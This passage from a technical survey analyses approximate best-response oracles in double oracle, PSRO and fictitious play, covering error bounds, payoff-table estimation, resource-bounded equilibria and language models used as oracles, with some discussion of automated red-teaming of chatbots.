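after T rounds. This tends to ½ + ε/2, so an ε of 0.05 gives a limit of 0.525 on a scale where the largest possible gain is 1.

The ½ remains even with perfect replies. The player chose the reply in round t using only the opponent's first t − 1 rounds, and the proof assumes the worst about how that reply does against the later ones. Averaged over all replies, the proof leaves about half of the opponent's play unaccounted for. The bound covers general two-player games, where *On the Approximation Performance of Fictitious Play in Finite Games* (2011) shows that fictitious play cannot guarantee much better than ½. For zero-sum games with perfect replies, Robinson's theorem gives the much stronger result that exploitability tends to zero. Neither Gemp and colleagues nor Leslie and Collins give a bound proportional to ε for zero-sum games with a constant error.

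Exploitability settles at or below 2ε in double oracle, but it can stay higher when players respond to each other's average strategy. For example, suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors start with rock and repeat their last reply until another option is better by more than ε = 0.01, so that every reply after the first is a 0.01-best response. At successive switches from scissors to rock, the average strategy approaches 27.7% rock, 33.0% paper and 39.3% scissors. Against this average, rock earns 0.063 and scissors earns 0.053, a difference of exactly ε. Each run of the same reply ends up about 19% longer than the last, so the average never settles, and exploitability keeps cycling between about 0.106 and 0.125, more than five times 2ε.

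For small ε, exploitability in this example is roughly proportional to √ε, so halving exploitability requires dividing ε by four. Double oracle would find the exact equilibrium with the same oracle, because 0.01-best responses are accurate enough to add paper and then scissors, and the linear program calculates the correct mixture.

### When the average error counts

A different procedure limits the damage from occasional oracle failures. Suppose that in each round t the row player uses a learning algorithm to choose a mixture xₜ, and the oracle replies with yₜ, with error εₜ. The row player's average regret r is how much more per round the best single row would have earned against the same replies. Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the mixtures and replies over T rounds.

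By the definition of regret, no row earns more against ȳ than the row player's average payoff plus r:

max over x′ of u(x′, ȳ) ≤ (1/T) Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ) + r.

On the other side, a single reply to x̄ can do no better for the column player than a separate best reply to each xₜ. The oracle's reply in round t is within εₜ of that best reply, so

min over y′ of u(x̄, y′) ≥ (1/T) Σₜ (u(xₜ, yₜ) − εₜ).

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the average payoff and leaves

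Exploitability(x̄, ȳ) ≤ r + (1/T) Σₜ εₜ.

Suppose payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the oracle's payoff is within 0.01 of the best response's in 99% of rounds but falls short by the maximum of 2 in the rest. The average error is about 0.03. In double oracle, an error of 2 in the last round could leave a player able to gain 2 by changing strategy.

Multiplicative weights, a standard way to achieve low regret, raises the probability of each strategy exponentially with its past payoff. For n strategies and payoffs between −1 and 1, the bound that Dinh and colleagues use is r ≤ √(2 ln n / T). A defender choosing among 20 configurations of a chatbot would need about 2,400 rounds to guarantee r ≤ 0.05. Each round requires calling the oracle once and scoring the resulting attack against all 20 configurations. This may be practical if a call is a single prompt, but probably not if it is a training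 run. The guarantee also covers only those 20 configurations as alternatives for the defender, although the attacker may use any reply.

Dinh and colleagues extend the result to online double oracle, where a player's list of strategies grows during play. If each added strategy is an ε-best response to the opponent's average play since the last addition, and the opponent also has vanishing regret, the exploitability of the players' average strategies falls to at most ε in the limit. The theorem assumes the same ε for every oracle call, so it does not allow for occasional large failures.

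### Oracles that reach a fraction of the best payoff

Some oracles come with a guarantee relative to the best payoff instead of a fixed margin. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, study a learner who wants a low loss on the worst of m objectives, such as recognising digits under several kinds of image corruption. An adversary uses multiplicative weights to put more weight on objectives where the learner has done badly. The learner's oracle then returns a solution whose weighted loss is at most α times the minimum. After T rounds, a random choice among the solutions found so far has an expected loss on the worst objective of at most

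ατ + √(2 ln m / T),

where τ is the lowest worst-case loss of any single solution. With α = 1.2, τ = 0.1, ten objectives and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.14. The proof is nearly the same as the regret argument above, and Chen and colleagues note that it also works for additive errors. The result has to be a mixture, because finding one solution with a comparable guarantee is NP-hard in general, even with a perfect oracle.

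Chen and colleagues get α from a different source in each of their two applications. In one, the learner picks people in a social network to spread a message, and a greedy algorithm provably achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reach. In the other, the oracle trains a neural network on images. They have no guarantee for this training and assume that it achieves some α. Anyone using a language model as the oracle has to make a similar assumption.

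A relative guarantee would be very useful in red-teaming. Suppose an attacker always finds a prompt with at least half the success rate of the best prompt against the current defence. If its attacks succeed 4% of the time on average over the rounds, no single prompt can succeed more than 8% of the time against the average defence. If its attacks never succeed, no successful prompt exists. This only follows because the assumption is so strong, since an attacker that always reaches half the best success rate must find a working attack whenever there is one.

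### Errors in the payoff table

Double oracle and PSRO also need payoffs for the strategies already found. Suppose every entry in the estimated payoff table is within δ of the true payoff, and let (x, y) be an equilibrium of the estimated restricted game, with estimated value v. No row in the table has an estimated payoff above v against y, so no row's true payoff against y exceeds v + δ. Likewise, no column in the table holds the row player's true payoff from x below v − δ. The two players' possible gains within the restricted game therefore sum to at most 2δ, so neither player can gain more than 2δ. If the oracle's replies to x and y are ε-best responses and are already in the restricted game, exploitability in the full game is at most 2ε + 2δ.

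By Hoeffding's inequality, if matches between one pair of strategies are independent and payoffs lie in a range of width c, the average over c² ln(2/p) / (2δ²) matches is within δ of the true payoff with probability at least 1 − p. With payoffs between −1 and 1, δ = 0.05 and 95% confidence, this is about 2,950 matches. McAleer and colleagues used a similar number, 3,000 hands per entry, but payoffs in Leduc poker cover a wider range, so their guaranteed accuracy is lower.

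Estimating a whole table takes more matches per entry, because each entry has its own chance of being wrong. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of methods that estimate games from simulations, replaces 2/p with 2N/p for a table with N unknown entries. In a symmetric zero-sum game with 20 strategies, each strategy has an expected payoff of 0 against itself, and the other entries come in pairs with opposite signs. This leaves 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs to estimate.

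| Pairs to estimate | Matches per pair | Total matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,950 | 2,950 |
| 190 (20 strategies) | 7,150 | 1.36 million |
| 4,950 (100 strategies) | 9,760 | 48 million |

The number of matches per pair grows logarithmically with the number of pairs, but quadruples when δ is halved. *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games* (2023) and *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) also combine a bound for each entry with a correction for the size of the table.

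Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable payoffs possible, so it often requires more matches than necessary. The survey also describes methods based on Bennett's inequality, which uses the variance. If an attack earns 1 in 1% of matches and −1 in the rest, and the user knows the variance, about 220 matches are enough for one pair instead of 2,950. All these calculations assume that the scores are right on average, so more matches do not correct a mistake that the judge makes in every match.

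Accurate payoff estimates guarantee low exploitability within the restricted game, but the resulting strategy may not resemble the equilibrium. *Policy Optimization and Statistical Inference for Online Contextual Matrix Games* (2026) bounds the distance to the nearest equilibrium by exploitability times a constant that depends on the true payoff matrix and can be very large. Suppose one row always earns 0 and the other always earns −0.01, so the row player uses only the first in equilibrium. Estimates with errors of up to 0.05 can reverse the order of the rows. The solver then puts all the weight on the second row, which is as far from equilibrium as possible but earns only 0.01 less. The weights in an estimated meta-strategy are therefore weak evidence about which attacks or defences matter most.

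### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

Many oracles generate several candidates, score each one and keep the highest scorer. That score is too high on average, because a candidate is more likely to come first if noise raised its score. Suppose 100 prompts each have a true success rate of 10%, and the user tries each of them 20 times. The best-scoring prompt will show a success rate of about 30% on average. If the noise is roughly normal, the upward bias for k equally good candidates is at most the standard error of a single score times √(2 ln k). In this example, that bound is about 20 percentage points.

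In double oracle, this bias can make an ordinary reply look like an improvement, so the algorithm keeps adding strategies that contribute nothing. If the user copies the winning score into the payoff table, the solver may also give the new strategy too much weight. Scoring errors can also lead to a worse reply being chosen. If every score is within δ of the true value, the chosen candidate may be up to 2δ worse than the best one, and this loss becomes part of the oracle's ε.

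Testing the winning prompt again on fresh matches removes the bias from its score. About 740 matches are enough to estimate its success rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Achieving that accuracy for all 100 prompts at once would take about 1,660 matches each, or 166,000 in total. Retesting only the winner will not find a better prompt that scored badly by chance in the first test.

### Why ε is unknown for a language model

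The guarantees above require a known ε, so the user needs an upper limit on how much better the best possible reply could be than the oracle's. Some oracles have such a limit. In simple games like Leduc poker, a program can compute the best response exactly by going through the whole game tree. In one of Adam and colleagues' games, both players choose a number between −1 and 1, and the first player's payoff changes by at most 11 per unit change in that player's number. On a grid with a spacing of 0.01, the best number is never more than 0.005 from a grid point, so checking only the grid points finds a payoff within 0.055 of the best.

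Nobody can currently certify a useful ε for a language model that searches over open-ended text. There are too many texts to check, and similar texts can have very different payoffs, since changing a few words may turn a failed attack into a successful one. The payoff of a text the model has tried therefore does not bound the payoffs of similar texts it has not tried. *Approximate exploitability* defines a practical measure that uses learned best responses instead of exact ones. With exact payoffs, this measure is lower than the true exploitability by the sum of the two learned responses' errors, but the method does not measure those errors.

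Drawing more samples from the same model does not solve this problem. If 3,000 independent attacks all fail, the user can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of the attacks the model writes under those conditions would succeed. This does not limit how much the best possible attack could earn. If the model's best reply earns 0 and a single unseen prompt earns 1, then ε is 1, however rarely the model would write that prompt.

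## Equilibria that look stable because the oracle cannot find the counter-strategy

Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors start double oracle from rock and use an oracle that never returns paper. The restricted equilibrium is rock against rock. The oracle can return either rock, which earns 0 against rock, or scissors, which loses 1, so it returns rock. Both players already have rock in their strategy sets, so the algorithm stops after one round with a reported exploitability of 0. The true exploitability is 2, because each player could gain 1 by switching to paper while the other plays rock.

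Double oracle is meant to stop when neither player has a better reply, but a program can only check whether the oracle has found one. The two conditions are equivalent only if the oracle finds a better reply whenever one exists. Here the oracle misses one, so the program stops and wrongly reports an equilibrium. More rounds would not help, because every further call also returns rock.

Starting from scissors gives the same false result, because the oracle adds rock and then finds nothing better. But if the user puts paper on both starting lists, the oracle returns scissors, then rock, and the algorithm ends at the uniform mixture, which is the true equilibrium. In this example, adding one strategy from another source, such as a human expert, is enough to correct the result.

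This oracle has an ε of 1, so the earlier bound of 2ε still holds and equals the true exploitability. But the user doesn't know ε, and testing the oracle on random opponents could make it look smaller than it is. Paper is the only best response when the opponent plays rock more than a third of the time and scissors less than a third. These mixtures make up one third of all possible mixtures, and the oracle can find an exact best response to the other two thirds. Unlike a random test, double oracle keeps adding replies until it reaches a mixture that nothing in the oracle's reachable set can beat, and in this example paper beats that mixture every time.

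### Resource-bounded equilibria

*GANGs* (Oliehoek et al., 2017) introduced the term "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium" for this kind of outcome. The paper studies generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator network produces artificial data and a classifier network tries to distinguish it from real data. Researchers usually train both networks by gradient descent, which changes their parameters in small steps.

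Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues explain in *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018) that training a generator against a classifier leads at best to a local equilibrium, where neither network can gain from a small change. A large change might still bring a large gain, and extra computation alone may not be enough to find it. In practice, a generator may produce only a few kinds of output, and a classifier may forget how to recognise fakes that the generator has stopped making.

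Their solution is to let each player use a mixture of networks. Computers store parameters with finite precision, so the number of possible networks is finite, though enormous. If a better network exists anywhere, a player can move towards it in a small step by giving it a little probability. Every local equilibrium in mixtures is therefore a true equilibrium. The remaining problem is to find the better network, and Oliehoek and colleagues expect even an ε-best response to be intractable in general. They therefore define what a player with limited resources can achieve:

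- The computable set contains the strategies that a player can compute as a best response with its resources. This is the player's reachable set.
- A resource-bounded best response is a strategy in this set that earns at least as much against the opponent's mixture as any other strategy in the set.
- A resource-bounded Nash equilibrium is a pair of mixtures for which each player may run its search once and neither finds a strategy that earns more.

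If f₁ and f₂ are the two players' search procedures, the last definition requires

u₁(x, y) ≥ u₁(f₁(y), y) and u₂(x, y) ≥ u₂(x, f₂(x)),

where u₁ and u₂ are the players' payoffs. Rock against rock meets this definition if neither player can reach paper. The definition applies whatever the reason for the limit, whether the search gets stuck or simply runs out of time. If both players can compute ε-best responses, a resource-bounded equilibrium is also an ε-equilibrium.

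Oliehoek and colleagues search for such equilibria with Parallel Nash Memory, which is essentially double oracle with approximate replies. They prove that if the algorithm stops, it has found a resource-bounded equilibrium. The mixtures contain only strategies that the same search procedures found earlier, so each procedure's best reply earns at least as much as the current mixture. If the total gain from the two replies is zero, each reply's gain must therefore be zero. The proof does not cover strategies that the search procedures cannot reach. As in ordinary double oracle, the worst-case payoff can also fall from one round to the next.

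The definition is harder to apply to a randomized search, since the same pair of mixtures may pass on one call and fail on the next. Oliehoek and colleagues started each search in their experiments from random parameters. When a search failed, they discarded the result and continued for a set number of rounds instead of stopping, which protects against an unlucky search.

Oliehoek and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 9 or 16 clusters, where it is easy to see whether a generator has missed one. The mixtures covered every cluster, while ordinary GANs left some out. On one task with nine randomly placed clusters, the mixtures used 1,463 parameters in total, compared with 7,653 for the GAN. They then trained new attackers of different sizes against the finished solutions. Even small attackers could exploit the GAN, while the measured exploitability of the mixtures stayed near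 zero against the largest attackers they tried.

That measurement is only a lower bound on true exploitability, and it can be negative if the attackers do worse than the strategies they are meant to replace. Oliehoek and colleagues interpret a negative result as "robust up to our computational resources to attack it". They consider the measure most useful for comparing two solutions attacked by searchers with the same resources.

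### The direction of the error

An incomplete search can make a defender seem either safer or weaker than it is, depending on whose strategies are missing. Let V(D, A) be the value of the game to the defender when the defender can use the strategies in D and the attacker those in A. The defender maximizes the payoff and the attacker minimizes it. If the attacker has only a smaller set A′, the minimum is over fewer options and cannot be lower. If the defender has only a smaller set D′, the maximum cannot be higher. Therefore

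V(D′, A) ≤ V(D, A) ≤ V(D, A′).

If both sets shrink, V(D′, A′) may be above or below the true value. The table shows rock-paper-scissors when one or both players lack paper. The last column gives the defender's average payoff from using the computed defence against an attacker who can use all three options.

| Who lacks paper | Computed defence | Computed value | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
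| Neither | ⅓ rock, ⅓ paper, ⅓ scissors | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker | ⅔ rock, ⅓ paper | ⅓ | −⅔ |
| Defender | ⅔ rock, ⅓ scissors | −⅓ | −⅓ |
| Both | Rock | 0 | −1 |

In rock-paper-scissors, when only the attacker's oracle fails to find paper, the defender appears to win ⅓ per round on average but can lose ⅔. When only the defender's oracle fails to find it, the computed value is correct for the defence found, but a better defence would secure 0. When both oracles fail to find it, the computed value happens to equal the game's true value, but the defence loses every round to an attacker who plays paper.

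Unlike the value, measured exploitability can be too low but not too high when a reply is missing on either side, because the missing reply hides a possible gain. This holds for a fixed pair of strategies and exact payoffs.

In this example, the two one-sided games bound the true value between −⅓ and ⅓. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) builds an algorithm from games of this type, in which one player may use any policy and the other only those found so far. But the unrestricted player in that algorithm is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, so it too can reach only some policies, and the bounds are no longer certain.

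Giving the defender more strategies can also make the resulting defence worse if the attacker's set is incomplete. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, illustrate this with a small matrix game. In the version below, the rows are defences, the columns are attacks and the entries are the defender's payoffs:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 |
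|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Defence 2 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

The value of the full game is 5⅓. Suppose the defender knows only defence 2 and the attacker knows only attack 3. The computed value is 5, which is slightly too low, but the defender can secure that much. If the defender now discovers defence 1, it switches, because defence 1 earns 8 against attack 3. The computed value rises to 8, but the defender's true worst case falls to 0, because defence 1 earns nothing against attack 4.

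Discovering another attack can also hurt the defender. If the attacker has only attacks 1 and 2, the defender can secure a computed value of 7 by playing defence 2 at least ⅝ of the time. Any such mixture earns at least 3.75 in the full game. Adding attack 3 makes the defender reduce the share of defence 2 to 6/11. This lowers the true worst case to about 3.27, because defence 2 is the better answer to attack 4, which is still undiscovered.

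Waugh and colleagues also prove that if the opponent may use every strategy in the full game, giving a player more options cannot make that player's equilibrium strategy more exploitable. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* notes that this strategy is also the least exploitable one that the restricted player can represent.

The effect is large in Leduc poker, where Waugh and colleagues measure exploitability for one player only, in thousandths of a bet per hand. Exploitability was 219 for a player that had prepared for an unrestricted opponent, even though it could not distinguish its own private card before the public card appeared. It rose to 491 for a player with full information that had prepared for an opponent who could tell only whether the public card matched the opponent's private card. Even the least exploitable equilibrium strategy for this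 second setting had an exploitability of 483. A defender trained more thoroughly against a limited attacker may likewise learn to rely on the attacker's limitations.

### Why a language model may miss a strategy

Drawing more samples can find a strategy that a model rarely writes, but not one it never writes. If each independent sample has probability p of containing the strategy, N samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. *HypoSpace* (2025) uses this formula to explain why models that must list many different hypotheses often repeat a few of them. With p = 10⁻⁹, a 95% chance of finding the strategy takes about 3 billion samples. The value of p depends on why the model misses the strategy, which may be a lack of skill, unfamiliar material, missing context or refusal.

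Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested how much a 9-billion-parameter model depends on familiar material when finding equilibria of zero-sum matrix games. It solved named textbook games perfectly. On unnamed random matrices, it succeeded in 34% of games with two options per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. The model succeeded on a game if the best of its four attempts had an exploitability below 0.10 after dividing by twice the payoff range. On the five-option games, it did no better than always mixing uniformly, which ignores the payoffs and succeeded in 4% of them.

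Extra samples helped little until the model had been trained on the task. Nie and colleagues trained it on solved games with two or three options and tested it on games with five. Its first answer succeeded in 33% of games and the best of four answers in 61%, compared with 0% and 2% for the untrained model. Adding solved examples to the prompt reduced the untrained model's success rate on two-option games from 34% to 10%. In these tests the model had to find an equilibrium, which is harder than finding a best response to a fixed mixture.

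Larger and newer models play unfamiliar games much better. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) generated new two-player betting games and ran more than 40,000 matches between twelve models. On the 27 games with exact solutions, frontier models achieved the equilibrium value, while weaker models fell short of it. The gap between the best and worst models was still large, at 3.3 chips per game across all 50 games and 5.6 on the eight hardest.

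Against a flawed opponent, a best response should win more than the equilibrium value. Shadarevian and colleagues found that reasoning about the opponent did not yet help when models played a single deal. Models gained about 0.7 chips per game when the researchers showed them the program they were playing against. A best-response oracle needs the same kind of information, but its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, limits how much it gets.

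In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) ask a language model to write a program that beats the current mixture of opponents. The prompt can include the opponents' source code, but a large population may not fit, so they summarise the opponents or include only some of them, such as the five with the most weight. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, strategies written with no information about the opponents lost by an average of 614 points over 1,000 throws to whichever of 43 hand-written test programs beat them by the most. With summaries, the average loss was 67 points.

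Suppose the prompt omits opponents with total weight w but describes the rest accurately, and payoffs lie in a range of width c. Against the full mixture, a best response to the remaining opponents then earns at most wc less than the true best response. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and 10% of the weight omitted, the loss is at most 0.2. More samples from the same prompt do not restore the missing information, although scoring them against the full mixture may identify a reply that happens to do well against it. Showing different opponents in different calls addresses the omission more directly.

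A model may also refuse to write a strategy it could write. If it refuses consistently, drawing more samples rarely helps, and the user has to change the prompt, the training or the model. Refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly across strategies. In a red-teaming game, the prompts a model refuses most often may be the ones that draw out the most harmful replies. If the program scores a refusal as a failed attack, double oracle can stop even though a successful attack exists, as it did in the example without paper.

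### Protection against limited opponents

The main argument for accepting a resource-bounded equilibrium is that real opponents have limited resources too. Preparing for attacks that nobody can find may weaken a strategy against the opponents it meets. *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings* (Bard, Johanson and Bowling, 2014) measured this trade-off in two-player Texas hold'em. It simplified the game by sorting similar hands into groups, where more groups allow finer distinctions. The table compares four strategies that use 12 groups per betting round but prepare for different opponents. Results are in thousandths of a big blind, the larger forced bet, per game. Exploitability here is one player's expected loss to a best response.

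| Opponent the strategy prepares for | Average result against nine limited strategies | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 groups | 19.0 | 436 |
| 8 groups | 18.9 | 379 |
| 12 groups | 15.8 | 289 |
| Unrestricted | −11.5 | 87 |

Preparing for the weakest opponent gave the best average result and the highest exploitability. The strategy prepared for an unrestricted opponent was by far the hardest to exploit, but it lost slightly even to the strategy built with the coarsest view of the game for both players. Bard and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the likely opponents and the stakes. They suggest that if the worst case is injury or death, worst-case performance may be the designer's only goal.

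A resource-bounded equilibrium may not protect against opponents stronger than the oracle, or against weaker ones that use a strategy the oracle cannot find. In the opening example, an opponent who always plays paper has fewer options than the oracle but beats its equilibrium strategy every time. The guarantee covers an attacker only if the oracle's reachable set contains everything that attacker can do, which may not hold for an attacker with a newer model or specialist knowledge. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) raises the related concern that testing against fixed opponents can reward agents that exploit those opponents' peculiar flaws but remain vulnerable themselves. Its evaluation therefore uses exact best responses.

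A resource-bounded equilibrium also requires a specific limit on resources. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (2015) gives an example in which a player must guess a secret from its encrypted form, using any amount of computation that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. A few more guesses always improve the chance of success and stay within that limit, so no best response exists. In some games, ignoring negligible gains restores an equilibrium. Oliehoek and colleagues avoid the problem because their reachable sets are finite. Limiting a language-model attacker to a fixed number of attempts of limited length also avoids it, but the result then applies only to that budget.

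## Prompted language models as oracles, and what more search buys

A language model can serve as a best-response oracle without any training. The user describes the game and the opponent in a prompt, and the model proposes a reply. Because a single proposal may be poor, many systems ask for several, score each one against the opponent's mixture and keep the best. The oracle's reachable set then depends on the prompt and the number of attempts as well as on the model. The reply can be an action, an instruction that steers another model, or a program that plays the whole game, and different errors can occur in each case:

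| Reply | Typical content of the prompt | Where errors enter |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The rules and one action the opponent may take | The model misjudges the game, or answers that one action instead of the mixture |
| Instruction | The situation and the instructions already tried | The second model ignores the instruction, or a judge miscalculates the payoff |
| Program | The rules and the opponents' code, or summaries of it | The program crashes, contains a mistake or suits too few opponents |

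### Actions

Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Thoughts*, asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to choose actions in five games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player cooperates or defects. In Colonel Blotto, the players divide troops among battlefields, and whoever takes more battlefields wins 1 point from the other. In Tennis Coach, each side chooses the order in which its four players, who differ in ability, meet the other side's players. In an all-pay auction, both sides pay their bids but only the higher bidder gets the prize. In Eleven-Twenty, each player asks for an amount between 11 and 20 and receives it, plus a bonus of 20 if it is exactly one less than the other player's request. To get a mixed strategy, Kempinski and colleagues repeated the prompt many times and used the frequency of each answer as its probability.

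The unaided model's exploitability was low in Colonel Blotto, although the paper's abstract describes its strategies as easily exploitable. The model spread its choices almost evenly over all 45 allocations of troops, and a nearly uniform mixture is hard to exploit even if the player has no understanding of the game. With eight units and three battlefields, which give 45 allocations, the best reply to the uniform mixture is to split the troops 3, 3 and 2, which earns only 0.31 per game. The model still leaned towards bad allocations. Its two most common choices left two battlefields empty, so they could draw at best.

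To improve on this, Kempinski and colleagues put the model inside three loops. Each loop prompts the model with one likely opponent action and asks for a response. The level-k loop draws the action from the previous round's mixture, which makes it a form of iterated best response. The fictitious-play loop draws it from all earlier rounds. Both loops then score the model's responses against samples of that earlier play and give more weight to those that score highest most often. The PSRO loop draws the action from an equilibrium of the restricted game and adds the model's most frequent response, without checking whether another response scores better.

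The table shows how much one player could gain by switching to a best response. The figures are comparable only within a row. In the other two games, all three loops reached 0.

| Game | Level-k | Fictitious play | PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 1 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Tennis Coach | 1 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| All-pay auction | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.059 |

The level-k loop repeated itself every three rounds in Colonel Blotto and every four in Tennis Coach, much as iterated best response cycles through rock, paper and scissors. The other two loops did better, but in Colonel Blotto they improved only modestly on the 0.31 of uniform random play. The PSRO loop's exploitability rose again from round 17, when Kempinski and colleagues began to drop old strategies to save computation.

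Naming a single opponent action in the prompt causes an error that even a perfect model could not avoid. In the version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy that earns ⅖ against each of the other three, the fourth strategy is the best response to an opponent who mixes rock, paper and scissors uniformly. But a perfect model answers paper when the prompt names rock, scissors when it names paper, and rock when it names scissors. It never proposes the fourth strategy, however often the loop calls the model. Scoring the answers against the full mixture does not help, because the fourth strategy is not among them.

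Kempinski and colleagues prove that a simplified PSRO loop reaches an equilibrium if the model has a nonzero chance of proposing each strategy, because the loop continues until it has collected them all. This is feasible with 45 allocations but not with 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts. A model choosing uniformly would need about 200 draws on average to propose all 45 allocations. The guarantee is lost if the loop stops at the first repeated proposal. The assumption can also fail because many systems exclude the least likely tokens when they sample, which may give some strategies zero probability.

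### Instructions

A solver can't consider every possible message in a negotiation, but it can easily handle a short list of instructions for writing messages. Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, applied this idea to scheduling meetings, trading fruit and debating, using models from Google's PaLM 2 family. In fruit trading, a strategy is a tone, such as "calm" or "assertive". The solver chooses a tone, a language model writes the message in that tone, and another model reads the finished dialogue and calculates each side's payoff.

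In the PSRO experiments, the oracle prompts a language model for k new instructions, scores each against the current mixture and keeps the highest-scoring one. The fruit-trading run started with the tones "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any", which gives no guidance. Over three rounds, the oracle added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic". The solver at first gave the most weight to "submissive", but by the end "assertive", "angry" and "enthusiastic" had the most weight. The oracle did extend the game, since human designers might not have put the added tones on the original list. It is unknown whether they are close to the best possible instructions.

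An instruction affects the game only if the writing model follows it. Gemp and colleagues checked this by having a model guess the instruction from the message. It recognised the tone in 43% of fruit-trading messages, compared with 33% by chance, but in only 17% of those meant to sound submissive. The solver had put the most weight on this tone, which the writing model conveyed least reliably. In meeting scheduling, the guesser identified the day the message was supposed to propose in 26% of cases, compared with 14% by chance. Some of these errors may come from the guesser. But if two instructions produce the same kind of message, they are effectively the same strategy, and the solver's choice between them makes little difference.

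The payoffs contain errors too. Gemp and colleagues tested the payoff model on short template dialogues with known outcomes. In fruit trading, the larger PaLM 2 model was off by an average of 6% of the payoff range, and by 14% when the players had agreed on a trade. The smaller model was off by an average of 55%. In one longer dialogue where the players had not reached an agreement, the larger model reported a trade of six kiwis for four blueberries and valued the blueberries at the wrong player's prices. An oracle that keeps the highest-scoring instruction will favour instructions whose scores are inflated by such errors.

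The paper also reports low average exploitability of 0.024 in debate, 0.010 in scheduling and 0.009 in fruit trading. These figures come from a different experiment, in which a standard solver computed equilibria over a fixed list of instructions. They show that players had little to gain by switching to another instruction on that list, but they don't measure what players could gain from instructions that the oracle might have invented.

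Gemp and colleagues also suggest showing the model all earlier instructions ranked by score and asking it to continue the list with higher-scoring ones, or drawing new instructions until one beats the current score. If the scores are accurate and the model has any chance of writing an improvement, the second method eventually finds one. At an equilibrium no improvement exists, so the search never stops unless the user sets a limit.

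### Programs

Once a language model has written a strategy as a program, a computer can play thousands of matches with it without calling the model again. A model that chooses each move itself needs 1,000 calls for 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors. Programs are also readable, so a person or another model can inspect the opponent's strategy.

In *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies*, Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues built a PSRO loop of this kind for checkers with CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model. Each run starts with three programs that the model wrote without information about an opponent. In every round, a solver finds an equilibrium among the existing programs, and the prompt includes the full code of the resulting mixture. The model writes several candidates, each plays 1,000 games against the mixture, and the one with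 the best win rate joins the population.

After five rounds, the three original programs had only about a quarter of the equilibrium weight, averaged over 20 runs. They made up three of the eight programs, so an equal share would have been 37.5%. The new programs were therefore stronger than the old ones, but the experiment does not show why. The model may have used the opponents' code to find good replies, or the programs may have been better because each was the best of several candidates. Bachrach and colleagues also compared the programs only with each other, so the whole population may have played poorly by outside standards.

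Hennes and colleagues tested their programs against outside opponents and varied the amount of search. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for 20 rounds of PSRO with three kinds of oracle:

- One attempt: the model writes a program, which joins the population whatever its score.
- Refinement: if the program loses to the current mixture, the model sees the result and revises the program, up to ten times.
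- Evolutionary search: AlphaEvolve, a system that runs many searches in parallel, repeatedly asks the model to modify earlier programs and favours those with high scores against the mixture.

The comparison also included ordinary PSRO, with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning as the oracle. The three language-model oracles saw summaries of the existing programs. One game was the 1,000-throw rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written programs, most of them from old competitions. The other was Leduc poker, with 100 hands against each of three opponents. One played a precomputed equilibrium strategy, one always called, and one folded whenever it could. The table shows the final mixture's average result against all outside opponents and its largest loss to any one of them.

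| Oracle | Leduc: average | Leduc: worst loss | Rock-paper-scissors: average | Rock-paper-scissors: worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40.4 | 19.6 | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| Refinement | 43.8 | 9.8 | 99.3 | 31.6 |
| Evolutionary search | 49.3 | 4.4 | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.3 | 58.4 | −108.9 | 423.2 |

In Leduc poker, each increase in search roughly halved the worst loss and improved the average result. These differences are large compared with the variation between runs. In rock-paper-scissors, refinement clearly helped, but the further gain from evolutionary search is uncertain. The reported worst loss was 31.6 ± 12.4 with refinement and 25.2 ± 20.3 with evolutionary search.

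More search also lowered the average result in rock-paper-scissors. Hennes and colleagues attribute this to the oracle's target, an equilibrium that gives weak programs little weight, so a thorough search concentrates on strong opponents and exploits weak ones less. Double oracle is supposed to behave like this, but users who expect weak opponents may prefer the less thorough oracle.

Further refinement might have improved these results, because the procedure stopped revising a program as soon as it no longer lost to the mixture. Both players choose from the same strategies in these games, so the mixture breaks even against itself. A program that only breaks even against the mixture is therefore no improvement, but the procedure accepted it without using the remaining revisions.

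These worst losses cover only the opponents in the test set, so they don't measure true exploitability. In Leduc poker there were three such opponents, and every language-model oracle's worst loss was to the equilibrium player. Since an equilibrium player may not exploit obvious mistakes, an opponent designed to beat the programs might win far more than 4.4 per match. The rock-paper-scissors program with the best average result has a similar hidden weakness. After its first throw, it uses randomness only to break ties, so an opponent running a copy of it could predict many of its moves.

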